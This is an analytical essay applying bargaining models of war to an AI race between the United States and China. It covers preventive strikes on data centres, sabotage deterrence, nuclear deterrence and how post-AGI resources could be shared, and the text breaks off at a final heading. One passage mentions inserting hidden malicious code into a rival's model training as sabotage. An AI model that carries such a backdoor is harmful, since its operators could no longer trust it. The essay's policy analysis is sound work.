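So far, A's strength has grown without A choosing to build it up, as when one economy outpaces another. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. They argue that if a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and there is peace.

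Suppose A and B split a prize worth 10 evenly, and A is considering a build-up that would raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 90% next year. If A doesn't build, each side gets 5. If A starts building and B notices, B attacks, because it expects 4.5 from fighting now, which is more than A can credibly offer. A also expects 4.5 from that war, so it would have done better not to start building.

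Now suppose B might not notice the build-up. A successful secret build-up gives A half the prize this year and 95% from then on, which is worth 9.05. Ignoring the build-up's cost, A gains by trying if the chance of escaping notice is above 11%.

B can work this out as well. If it sees no sign of a build-up and does nothing, it gets 5 if A is innocent but only 0.95 if A is building in secret. If it attacks, it gets 4.5 either way. B therefore does better on average by attacking once it thinks the chance of a secret build-up is above about 12%, so it may attack even when A is very probably innocent. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that states may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

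An AI build-up is partly visible because it needs large data centres. Some go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even that would give a rival some warning. But many smaller sites could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The article also quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Companies rent computing power from one another, sometimes under secret agreements.

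The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), adds that a country can run a data centre on another country's territory. Better algorithms also let a developer get more out of the same chips. A state could therefore become considerably stronger without building anything new that a satellite could photograph.

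The most worrying hidden build-up would be an AI company secretly automating its own research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it at least plausible that companies would do this if it could produce extremely powerful systems within months. It also gives reasons to doubt that they could keep it secret. Training such systems might require serving up-to-date models to many customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as more people know and more is at stake. In the example, though, a rival's suspicion of one in eight that there is a hidden build-up is enough to make a peace deal fail.

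Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case also requires a government that can call off the build-up. Much of the investment in AI comes from companies with commercial reasons for it, and a government that stopped them would give up economic growth as well as military strength. Rivals may also not distinguish a company's progress from the state's. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, beat the best human players of the board game Go, and research cited by Patell and Guest found that Chinese military analysts consistently treated this as a sign of American state power.

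### What the terms mean in an AI race

In the AI version, p2 is a rival government's forecast, right or wrong, of its opponent's strength once the opponent has far better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. Brundage thinks the point of no return might be, or might seem, only weeks or months away. (He calls an attack made for this reason pre-emptive, but it is preventive in the sense used here.)

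Real governments are much less sure than B was in the example that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest point out that governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose B thinks there is a chance r that A will gain a decisive advantage next year, and that otherwise the odds will stay even. If A offers B everything this year and war would do B 0.5 of harm, B attacks when r is above 14%. The threshold rises to 26% if the harm is 2, and to 44% if it is 3. Doubt makes war less likely, but when war would do B little harm, B will attack even if it thinks the chance of A gaining a decisive advantage is fairly small.

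*Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises the standard models for assuming that states see power shifts coming, when real states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. When the model includes that uncertainty, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This argument may apply less well to AI. A government that judged by past capabilities would underestimate a sudden jump, but this would keep it from attacking only until it saw the jump coming.

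The discount factor d measures how much leaders care about the future. In the example with a jump to 90%, B would accept this year's concession if it valued each year at less than two-thirds of the one before. Leaders who expect to leave office soon may discount the future this heavily when trade or influence is at stake, but probably not when their country's survival is.

The prize has a fixed size in the model, but advanced AI could make it grow. Suppose A's AI would multiply the yearly prize from next year on, but an attack would prevent this. With the same jump to 90%, B would rather wait if the prize became more than about 4.4 times as large. B's small share would then be worth about 39% of today's prize each year, which is what B needs for waiting to match attacking. A larger prize doesn't help if A gains a decisive advantage, because B could no longer insist on any share and would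 have to hope that A chose to be generous.

Promises of generosity are hard to believe for the same reason. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". A country's behaviour today, while other countries can still constrain it, may be a poor guide to what it would do once they cannot. Penalties can also lose their force, because if AI makes an economy many times larger, a fine or forfeited deposit that looks enormous now might look trivial later. Fearon assumed fixed motives, but Patell and Guest add that motives may change. Even if a rival trusts the present American government, a later one may want different things, and the prospect of dominance may change what leaders want. Any way of making such promises believable would have to still work after the advantage arrives.

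The last term, c, covers everything the declining side would lose by attacking, which could range from the consequences of a failed cyberattack to those of a nuclear war. A high c makes an attack less likely, but it also weakens the threat that would deter a build-up. The model also assumes that victory settles the dispute permanently, whereas a strike on data centres might only delay a programme whose researchers and ideas survived. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. Fearon himself, in a chapter for Perry World House, doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a state with well-protected nuclear forces.

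## Would states attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, proposed that the United States plan for preventive military strikes on the data centres that train and run China's most advanced AI, possibly before that AI reaches human level. His proposal appeared in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

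*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, reports that Stokes also urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify such action. It quotes the arms analyst William Hartung, who thought it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what China might later do with them. The article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not American policy.

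In the model, an attack is a war that settles the dispute for good, but governments have many smaller options. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, in a chapter for Perry World House, counts cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes as possible preventive attacks. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, researchers or the AI models themselves. Governments have used or considered nearly all these methods against states developing nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of a wider conflict with the United States.

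### Peace through the threat of sabotage

The best-known argument that states would attack is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and to stop that rival by force if necessary. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because neither would survive the retaliation. A government has little reason to bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

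*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It says such a standoff may be the default, and that the threat of sabotage alone might make countries hold back.

This is the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, where A doesn't build up its strength because B would see the build-up and attack. The threat works only if B would rather attack than let A succeed. The proposal therefore relies on the same condition that produces preventive war, and on A recognising that condition in time. If A thinks B is bluffing, or that it can build in secret, the threat fails and B has to decide whether to attack.

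In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use similar reasoning to argue against an American race for superintelligence. The case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, rivals have a strong reason to stop the United States before it wins, so racing makes a great-power war more likely. They also argue that a race would increase the risk of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can reject the argument about war, but then has much less reason to race.

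### Would sabotage work?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the proposal into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. In the example, the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
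- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage holds back an American bid for superintelligence. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That would not always mean war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and the claims affect one another. For example, Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

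Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. Suppose A and B evenly split a prize worth 1 a year, and A will gain a decisive advantage next year, after which B gets nothing. As before, each side values next year at 0.9 of this one. If sabotage delays A's advantage by a year, B keeps its half of the prize for one more year, which is worth 0.45 today. Suppose also that B would lose 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of holding the whole prize for ever. B will then sabotage A only if doing so raises the chance of nuclear war by less than about 0.45 percentage points.

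| How long sabotage delays A | Value to B today | Largest added risk of nuclear war that B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.45 | 0.45% |
| 3 years | 1.22 | 1.2% |
| 5 years | 1.84 | 1.8% |
| For good | 4.50 | 4.5% |

If B also expects A to end B's existence as a state, and counts that as a further loss of 5, every figure in the last two columns doubles. Even then, B would accept only a small added risk of nuclear war to gain a year. Hacking a training run might keep the added risk that small, but a missile attack on American soil very probably would not. This fits Delaney's view that cyberattacks are far more likely than missile strikes, and missile strikes more likely than nuclear ones.

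It is unclear how long an attack would delay a rival's AI programme. Delaney points out that AI computing power is concentrated in a few places that are fairly easy to damage. An attacker could also insert hidden malicious code into a model's training, or claim to have done so, leaving the victim unable to trust the model for military work. But a determined government could move its data centres underground or spread training across many sites. That would take time and money, which might let the attacker catch up.

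Critics also doubt that either side would know when to act. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas AI improves by degrees. A government could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down, yet the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. Delaney also argues that a state that begins with minor sabotage shows where its limits are while leaving time to negotiate. In bargaining terms, minor sabotage can be a costly signal, because it risks retaliation that a bluffing state would prefer to avoid.

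States could also make the trigger clearer by agreeing on it beforehand. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Perry World House, allows for threats of military action in extreme cases, but ties them to breaches of agreed safety and security standards. He distinguishes this from a strike that happens partly because no such standards exist. This approach would require an agreement that both sides could check, and rivals who had one would have less need for threats.

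Several RAND researchers have examined the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess its comparison with mutual assured destruction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that restraint, reassurance and resilience are better than having great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce limits on AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop the case for resilience, which means making the AI industry able to withstand an attack so that a rival would gain little from launching one.

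Making an AI programme harder to sabotage weakens deterrence by sabotage. Delaney notes that someone who wants the threat of sabotage to work should favour remote data centres, which a rival could destroy with few deaths, and security weak enough for foreign spies to see what is happening inside. Someone who wants the leader to win should favour the opposite. Mueller adds that good defences may not stop attacks that carry very little risk for the attacker. A hacker who risks almost nothing has little reason to hold back, even if the chance of success is tiny. Protecting data centres also takes years, during which a rival can see that it is losing its chance to attack.

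### Why Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still protect states

Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 chapter for Perry World House, that even superintelligence probably couldn't make it safe to invade a state with well-protected nuclear forces. This challenges the argument for attacking, which assumes that a state without the best AI would end up at its rival's mercy.

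Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, and before nuclear weapons it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Despite a vastly larger arsenal and economy, the United States has not been able to overthrow the North Korean government, or even to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks the situation would be much the same if AI made the American economy many times larger.

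To escape this, a state would need either to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and hit them at about the same time. Suppose an enemy has 200 weapons in separate places, and an attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Even at 99.9%, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives.

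More fundamentally, Fearon argues that nobody could know those percentages. The attack would depend on thousands of steps and pieces of equipment working as intended, and no one could rehearse it under real conditions. Better AI might produce better simulations, but it would be very hard to tell whether they were better. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that the defender could make the task harder with decoys.

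A single cyberattack might avoid this problem by disabling the whole command system at once. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender could also disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper.

He thinks perfect defence would be even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. A state that feared its missiles would no longer get through could hide nuclear weapons near its enemy's ports, on the seabed or inside the enemy's territory. Since smugglers can bring in huge quantities of drugs, he suggests, a government could bring in small nuclear devices. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of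 American missile defences.

Fearon does not claim that nuclear weapons abolish war between great powers. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Suppose winning a dispute is worth v to one side and nuclear war would cost it D. If the other side will give way unless war breaks out first, it is worth running a risk r of nuclear war as long as

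r < v / (v + D).

If D is 100, a state with 10 at stake will accept a risk of up to about 9%. An opponent with 2 at stake will accept only about 2%, even if it has the stronger army. The formula doesn't include conventional strength, but Fearon claims only that how much each side cares becomes at least as important as the conventional balance.

This reduces the reason for a preventive attack. In the earlier model, B attacked because it expected to be unable to resist A's demands once A had a decisive advantage. If B can still threaten A's cities, it can refuse demands that matter enough to it, so it loses less by waiting. Nuclear weapons also make attacking more dangerous, because the country whose data centres are threatened can raise the risk of nuclear war too. But a government that feared for its survival might accept more risk than one that only wanted to win a race, which is part of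 why the sabotage threat could work.

Smaller disputes remain possible. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, for example by helping China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He suspects that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers must cross open ground under better surveillance and fire. But he acknowledges that a state that could disrupt its enemy's communications while protecting its own might gain a great advantage, at least for a while.

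A war that began over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on data centres. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI played no part in causing the war. Delaney adds that strikes on American soil would seem less extraordinary once such a war had begun.

### What leaders believe

A government that didn't accept Fearon's argument could still attack. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than how close advanced AI really is or what it could do.

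Fearon's argument also has a weak point, because something can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. He accepts that nobody can describe in advance what a superintelligence could do, yet much of his case consists of countermeasures to methods people have already thought of.

He argues this way because, if AI can be assumed to do anything that physics allows, there is no limit to the threats one can imagine, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. He therefore looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. For example, an AI cannot predict which way an attack will come if a general decides by tossing a coin in private. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could take control of people's minds.

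The lack of a realistic test is a stronger argument than the list of countermeasures, because it doesn't depend on guessing the AI's methods. A leader who ordered a disarming strike would be risking cities on a forecast that nobody could test, however clever the plan. This argument is less reassuring if leaders come to trust their AI systems' forecasts without testing them, perhaps because those systems have been right about so much else.

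A leader who thinks a rival's success would be fatal still has to believe that an attack would help. Mueller points out that a war over AI requires both that someone wants to attack and that deterrence fails. False beliefs can also prevent war, because a leader who overestimates the enemy's defences may decide against an attack that would have worked.

LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence matters most in the AI race, more than AI itself. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AI threatens to end deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead. The argument makes winning less attractive in both cases, but it removes the need for a preventive attack only if deterrence survives.

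These uncertainties create a problem for government advisers. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether experts should tell leaders how powerful AI may become, because leaders who believe them may be more willing to attack. Clark expects most people's first reaction to be that not telling leaders is "crazy", but doesn't think that settles the question. Secrecy would not last long anyway, since Chinese officials were already worried by American models in 2026 and Stokes's proposal was public.

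### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash, the researchers who judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, base their assessment on four variables and three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war. The variables, as Clark quotes them from the later RAND version, correspond closely to parts of the model:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, which depends on how large, how fast and how lasting it would be;
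- how well different kinds of preventive attack would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict over its demands once it is stronger.

Leaders are under the most pressure to attack when they expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. Even then, they would need to believe that their enemies were committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war as bad as what they feared. A government could easily hold one or two of these beliefs without holding them all, which helps explain why the risk might be low even though the motive is strong.

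More surprisingly, Burdette and Demelash judge preventive war relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than as a way to prevent one. They think the greater danger may come from the country that has just gained the monopoly rather than from one that is falling behind.

One possible reason, in the model, is that a follower may gain no more by attacking than by waiting. Suppose attacking costs either side 4, and the follower's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 10%. If it attacks now, it expects winnings of 5 minus the cost of 4, which leaves 1. If it waits, it can get this year's whole prize, also worth 1, but nothing afterwards, because a later war would be worth less than zero to it.

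A leader with a monopoly might have a 90% chance of winning now, which will fall to 50% when its rival catches up. It expects 9 − 4 = 5 from attacking. If it waits, it gets this year's prize, worth 1, and a later settlement worth 5 − 4 = 1, or 0.9 today, for a total of 1.9. So the leader attacks, even though its odds would fall by the same amount as the follower's. Its superior AI might also lower the cost of attacking. But if its rival could still respond with nuclear weapons, the cost could far exceed 7.1, the level at which attacking would stop being worthwhile.

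The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still rates the probability of war as low, but now says that preventive "attacks", rather than preventive wars, are more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The change matters because a country could sabotage its rival's AI without starting a war, so there could be a good deal of sabotage even if war is unlikely.

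By late summer 2026 the United States was only "months" ahead of China in the most advanced AI models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Stokes's report cites and 华侨网 relays. The report also says that China could make a sudden breakthrough in robotics, so a country could lead in models without leading in everything else that would decide a war.

A small lead should make the follower less afraid. If A's decisive advantage lasted only one year and A did nothing irreversible with it, B would lose half of one year's prize, a loss worth 0.45 today, and then recover. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. Spying would serve that plan much better than sabotage. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control a powerful AI built by a private company.

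Delaney mentions that China might not be able to compete even with stolen copies of the best American models, because it has less computing power. A lead of months could also grow if the leader's AI sped up its own research. If the follower does catch up quickly, the leader has only a short time to protect its monopoly, which makes an attack tempting. Close competition therefore strengthens this reason for preventive war, though it weakens the other.

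### Slowing a rival without attacking it

Governments that fear a rival's progress can try to obstruct it without force. They can block sales of advanced chips or chipmaking tools to the rival, restrict trade, or bar its companies from their countries' cloud computing services. These measures waste some of what both sides could have gained, but much less than a war would.

Suppose A's chance of winning will jump from 50% to 90% next year unless B prevents it. B can keep the odds even by restricting what A can buy, which costs B k each year. If the two sides go on splitting the prize evenly, B gets 0.5 − k a year, which is worth 5 − 10k in total. If war would cost B 0.5, an attack is worth 4.5, so B prefers obstruction when k is less than 0.05, or 5% of the yearly prize. If war would cost B 3, an attack is worth only 2, and B would rather obstruct than attack or give in as long as k is less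 than 0.3.

The restrictions also hurt A. It will accept them only if they leave it better off than fighting would, so at a war cost of 0.5 it too can lose up to 0.05 a year. Both sides would avoid these losses if A could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. When it can't, they may settle for obstruction.

The restrictions may prevent an attack even if they only slow A's rise. In the earlier example, B accepted a jump in A's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but not one to 60%. If export controls spread the climb to 90% over eight years, at five percentage points a year, A can compensate B at every step and B has no reason to attack. This works only if A can't suddenly catch up by getting around the controls, for example by finding more efficient algorithms.

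Obstruction is less useful for reassuring both sides at once. A country that leads in chips can use export controls to slow its follower, but the follower may have no similar controls to use against the leader. Its other ways of slowing the leader would be mostly forms of sabotage. Controls that make Washington feel safer could also leave Beijing further behind and more afraid of a lasting American advantage.

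Rivals could instead agree to slow down together. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on America's, and that the United States would be less likely to escalate if offered such a deal. Shared dangers could add to the incentive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for cooperation.

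## Can AI make the stakes impossible to divide?

A joint slowdown would give the sides more time, but one side might eventually build AI strong enough to dominate everyone else. If only one side can have that power, there may seem to be nothing to bargain over. In the basic model, A and B could settle on any share between 60 and 80. If the prize is a holy site or a throne, the only possible shares may be 0 and 100, both outside that range.

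Fearon doubts that the stakes in many disputes are impossible to divide, because rivals can often pay for what they cannot split. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also link two disputes, so that each side gives way in one of them. If neither approach works, they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war between families.

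Rulers often reject such solutions. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war of 1870 was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody proposed alternating kings. He attributes this to custom and domestic politics, not to the nature of thrones. Princes in earlier centuries bought, sold and partitioned land quite freely, and nationalism later made that much harder.

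### A lottery would beat war

Powell goes further and argues that a deal better than war exists even when nobody can divide the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A and B have equal chances of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side. Tossing a coin for the prize is worth 50 to each, because it offers the same chance of winning without the costs.

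However, if A wins the toss, B gets nothing by accepting the result but still expects 30 from war. B therefore fights, and A can expect only 30 too. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't then go to court. He concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist causes of war instead of three.

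The lottery works if the loser does better by conceding than by fighting. A penalty of more than 30 for breaking the agreement would be enough. A war cost of more than 50 to each side would also be enough, since B would then rather have nothing than fight. A could also pay B slightly more than 30 when A takes the prize. B would then have no reason to fight, and A would keep almost 70.

Powell's argument also applies to actors who like risk. In the earlier example, A and B each valued a share of the prize at the square of its size, A had a 70% chance of winning, and no division could satisfy both. Both would prefer a lottery for the whole prize with 70–30 odds, which would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, to war, which would be worth 0.6 and 0.2. The remaining problem is again holding the loser to the result.

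This reasoning assumes that people care only about who gets the prize and what they lose in the process. A government might survive losing a holy city in battle but not losing it on a coin toss, in which case war and a lottery are not equivalent. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* says that a lottery's loser needs a reason to concede, but it also lists prizes that the parties can neither divide nor allocate at random as a separate cause of conflict.

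### Can rivals share a decisive advantage?

Two rivals can't each have a decisive strategic advantage over the other. But states would want that advantage mainly for what it could bring them, such as wealth, safety and influence over the future, and they can share at least some of those things.

A lottery for the advantage itself would be very hard to enforce. Suppose the United States and China tossed a coin for the right to build superintelligence alone. The loser would have to hold back while the winner built it, which is when preventive war is most tempting. Compensation is difficult too, because most of the prize does not exist yet. If the winner can transfer only 2 today and has to promise the other 28, the loser must again rely on a rising side's promise. Taking turns would require whoever went first to give up decisive power voluntarily.

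Joint control avoids choosing a winner, but the owners have to agree on what the AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that two nations that can't agree on a policy for a shared system may prefer to build one each, which could start an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. The nations could instead share a system and give each side a veto over its military uses. This would prevent either from using the AI to dominate the other, so it would appeal more to a state that feared domination than to one that hoped to dominate.

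The remaining option is to divide what the AI produces. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If they agree to share, each can have 5,000. Both sides have steeply diminishing returns and value every tenfold increase equally, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is therefore worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100. Each would accept 1% of the total to avoid the gamble, so almost any division is better for both than racing.

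A side demands more as its chance of winning rises. The United States would want at least 40% of the resources if it had a 90% chance of winning, and at least 91% if it had a 99% chance. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Forethought therefore argues for settling early, while both could still lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of power to a 20% chance of all of it, but that this reason to share disappears once one country has won.

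### Who gains from sharing?

Forethought's example depends heavily on how the two sides value resources. Suppose the contest for a decisive advantage destroys a tenth of the resources, so the winner gets 9,000 units and the loser still gets 1. If each side is equally likely to win, the bargaining range is as follows.

| How each side values resources | Smallest share each would accept | Shares for A that both prefer to the contest |
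|---|---|---|
| Every tenfold increase counts equally | 1% | 1% to 99% |
| By the square root of the amount | 23% | 23% to 77% |
| In proportion to the amount (linear) | 45% | 45% to 55% |
| By the square of the amount | 64% | None |

Actors who value resources linearly gain from a deal only by avoiding the destruction that conflict would cause. If conflict destroyed nothing, they would have no reason to prefer an equal split to an even chance of taking everything.

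Many people hope that AI will make everyone so rich that greed becomes pointless. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that if resources grew a thousandfold, the difference between getting half of them and getting 90% would seem small compared with the gain from growth. Suppose A now holds half the world's resources and values every tenfold increase equally. Keeping half after the growth is worth three such increases, and taking 90% is worth about 3.26. So A would not try to take 90% if the attempt had more than about an 8% chance of starting a war that left A with only what it has today. If A instead valued every added unit of resources equally, it would accept a risk of up to about 44%.

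But growth gives A a reason to hold back only if trying to take more would put that growth at risk. On this measure, going from half of the total to 90% is worth 0.26 whether or not the total has grown. If A could wait for the new wealth to arrive and then safely take B's share, abundance would give it no reason to hold back.

Wealth may also change what people want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that very rich people may turn to the desires for which extra resources lose value most slowly. Another comfortable house adds little for someone who already owns several, but a person who wants to fill the universe with happy beings, or with monuments to themselves, would still value another galaxy. Growth could therefore make sharing easier at first, as people satisfy their ordinary wants, and harder later, when the unlimited ones remain.

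### Dividing the long-run future

A state with a decisive advantage might also impose its values on everyone else for a very long time. Rivals could still divide control of the future if they care about different parts of it. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a world in which most people want a good society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted.

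This bargain works only if the majority doesn't much mind what happens in the other galaxies. If each side thought the other's way of life was an atrocity wherever it happened, a border between them would satisfy neither. They might still compromise by banning the practices each found worst everywhere, but then neither side would be free to do as it liked in its own territory.

People with unlimited ambitions gain less from trade, especially if each has a very specific idea of the best use of resources. Forethought gives the example of two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Each may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

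An exception arises if both sides also value something in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people with linear preferences can gain a lot by funding goods that everyone values. Suppose two sides have 50 units each. A side gets 1 from every unit spent on its own project, nothing from the other's project, and 0.6 from every unit that anyone spends on a shared goal. Each side gets 50 if both fund only their own projects, and 60 if they put all 100 units into the shared goal. But each would do better still by funding its own project while the other funded the shared goal, so this deal also needs a credible commitment.

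### Rank, survival and sovereignty

Some goals, such as being the most powerful country, conflict however rich everyone becomes. In the earlier example, two sides have even odds of winning a prize of 100, and each loses 20 by fighting. If neither cares about rank, both prefer peace when each gets between 30 and 70. If each side also gains a bonus R from having more than the other, and neither gets it when they are equal, war is worth 30 + R/2 to each. When R is 20, the range narrows to between 40 and 60. When R is more than 40, no split can satisfy both, because war is worth more than 50 to each side and any split leaves at least one side with 50 or less and no bonus.

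Rivals can sometimes divide rank as well, by leading in different fields. One country might lead in AI models and another in robotics, and each could tell its citizens that its own field mattered more. This wouldn't satisfy governments that want to come first in military power, because they want to be able to win a war.

Although a country can't half exist, two countries can both survive, so they don't have to divide survival between them. Each needs enough assurance that the other won't destroy it. If A and B each feel safe only with at least a 60% chance of winning a war, their chances would have to add up to at least 120%, so no balance of power can reassure both. If each needs only enough strength to make attacking it not worthwhile, as nuclear-armed states do, both can feel safe at once. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* likewise holds that strong defences could keep countries secure despite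 very unequal resources, though it leaves the detailed argument for later.

Sovereignty can be divided because it combines many separate powers. As Forethought's 2026 article notes, members of what became the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies. Rivals with advanced AI could similarly guarantee each other's territory and domestic independence while sharing control of the most dangerous systems. Making that guarantee last is difficult, and money can't replace it, because a country can't benefit from compensation once it no longer exists.

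### When offering money makes things worse

Fearon's side payments work only if people will accept money for what they give up, which is not always true. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the study, but 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students were absolutists, who ruled them out however much their people would benefit.

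The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked Palestinian students to accept two states and recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel. A second version added $1 billion a year from Israel for ten years. The third replaced the money with an Israeli apology and recognition of the Palestinians' right to their own state.

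Adding money or another practical benefit to a deal reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts, but increased both anger and support for violence among absolutists. A symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. Among absolutist students, for example, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger, even though participants did not become more confident that the deal would work. The participants were reacting to imaginary deals that they had no power to sign, but leaders who depend on such people's support may have little more freedom to compromise.

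Sacred values don't rule out every deal between Israelis and Palestinians. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of both groups to compare 256 possible agreements, and found 55 that both preferred to the status quo. Unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone was among the popular terms, and access can be easier to share than ownership if most people want to pray there.

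A technology can also become sacred, and quite quickly. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) found that a small but politically significant share of Iranians treated nuclear energy this way. Both offers of material rewards and threats of punishment made these people angrier at a deal to give it up. The study did not find the same pattern for nuclear weapons, so military importance alone does not seem to make a technology sacred. If citizens came to see their country's AI programme as a matter of national dignity, offering a generous payment to limit it could be worse than offering nothing, and an equal public sacrifice by the rival might work better.

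## What would make a promise of restraint believable?

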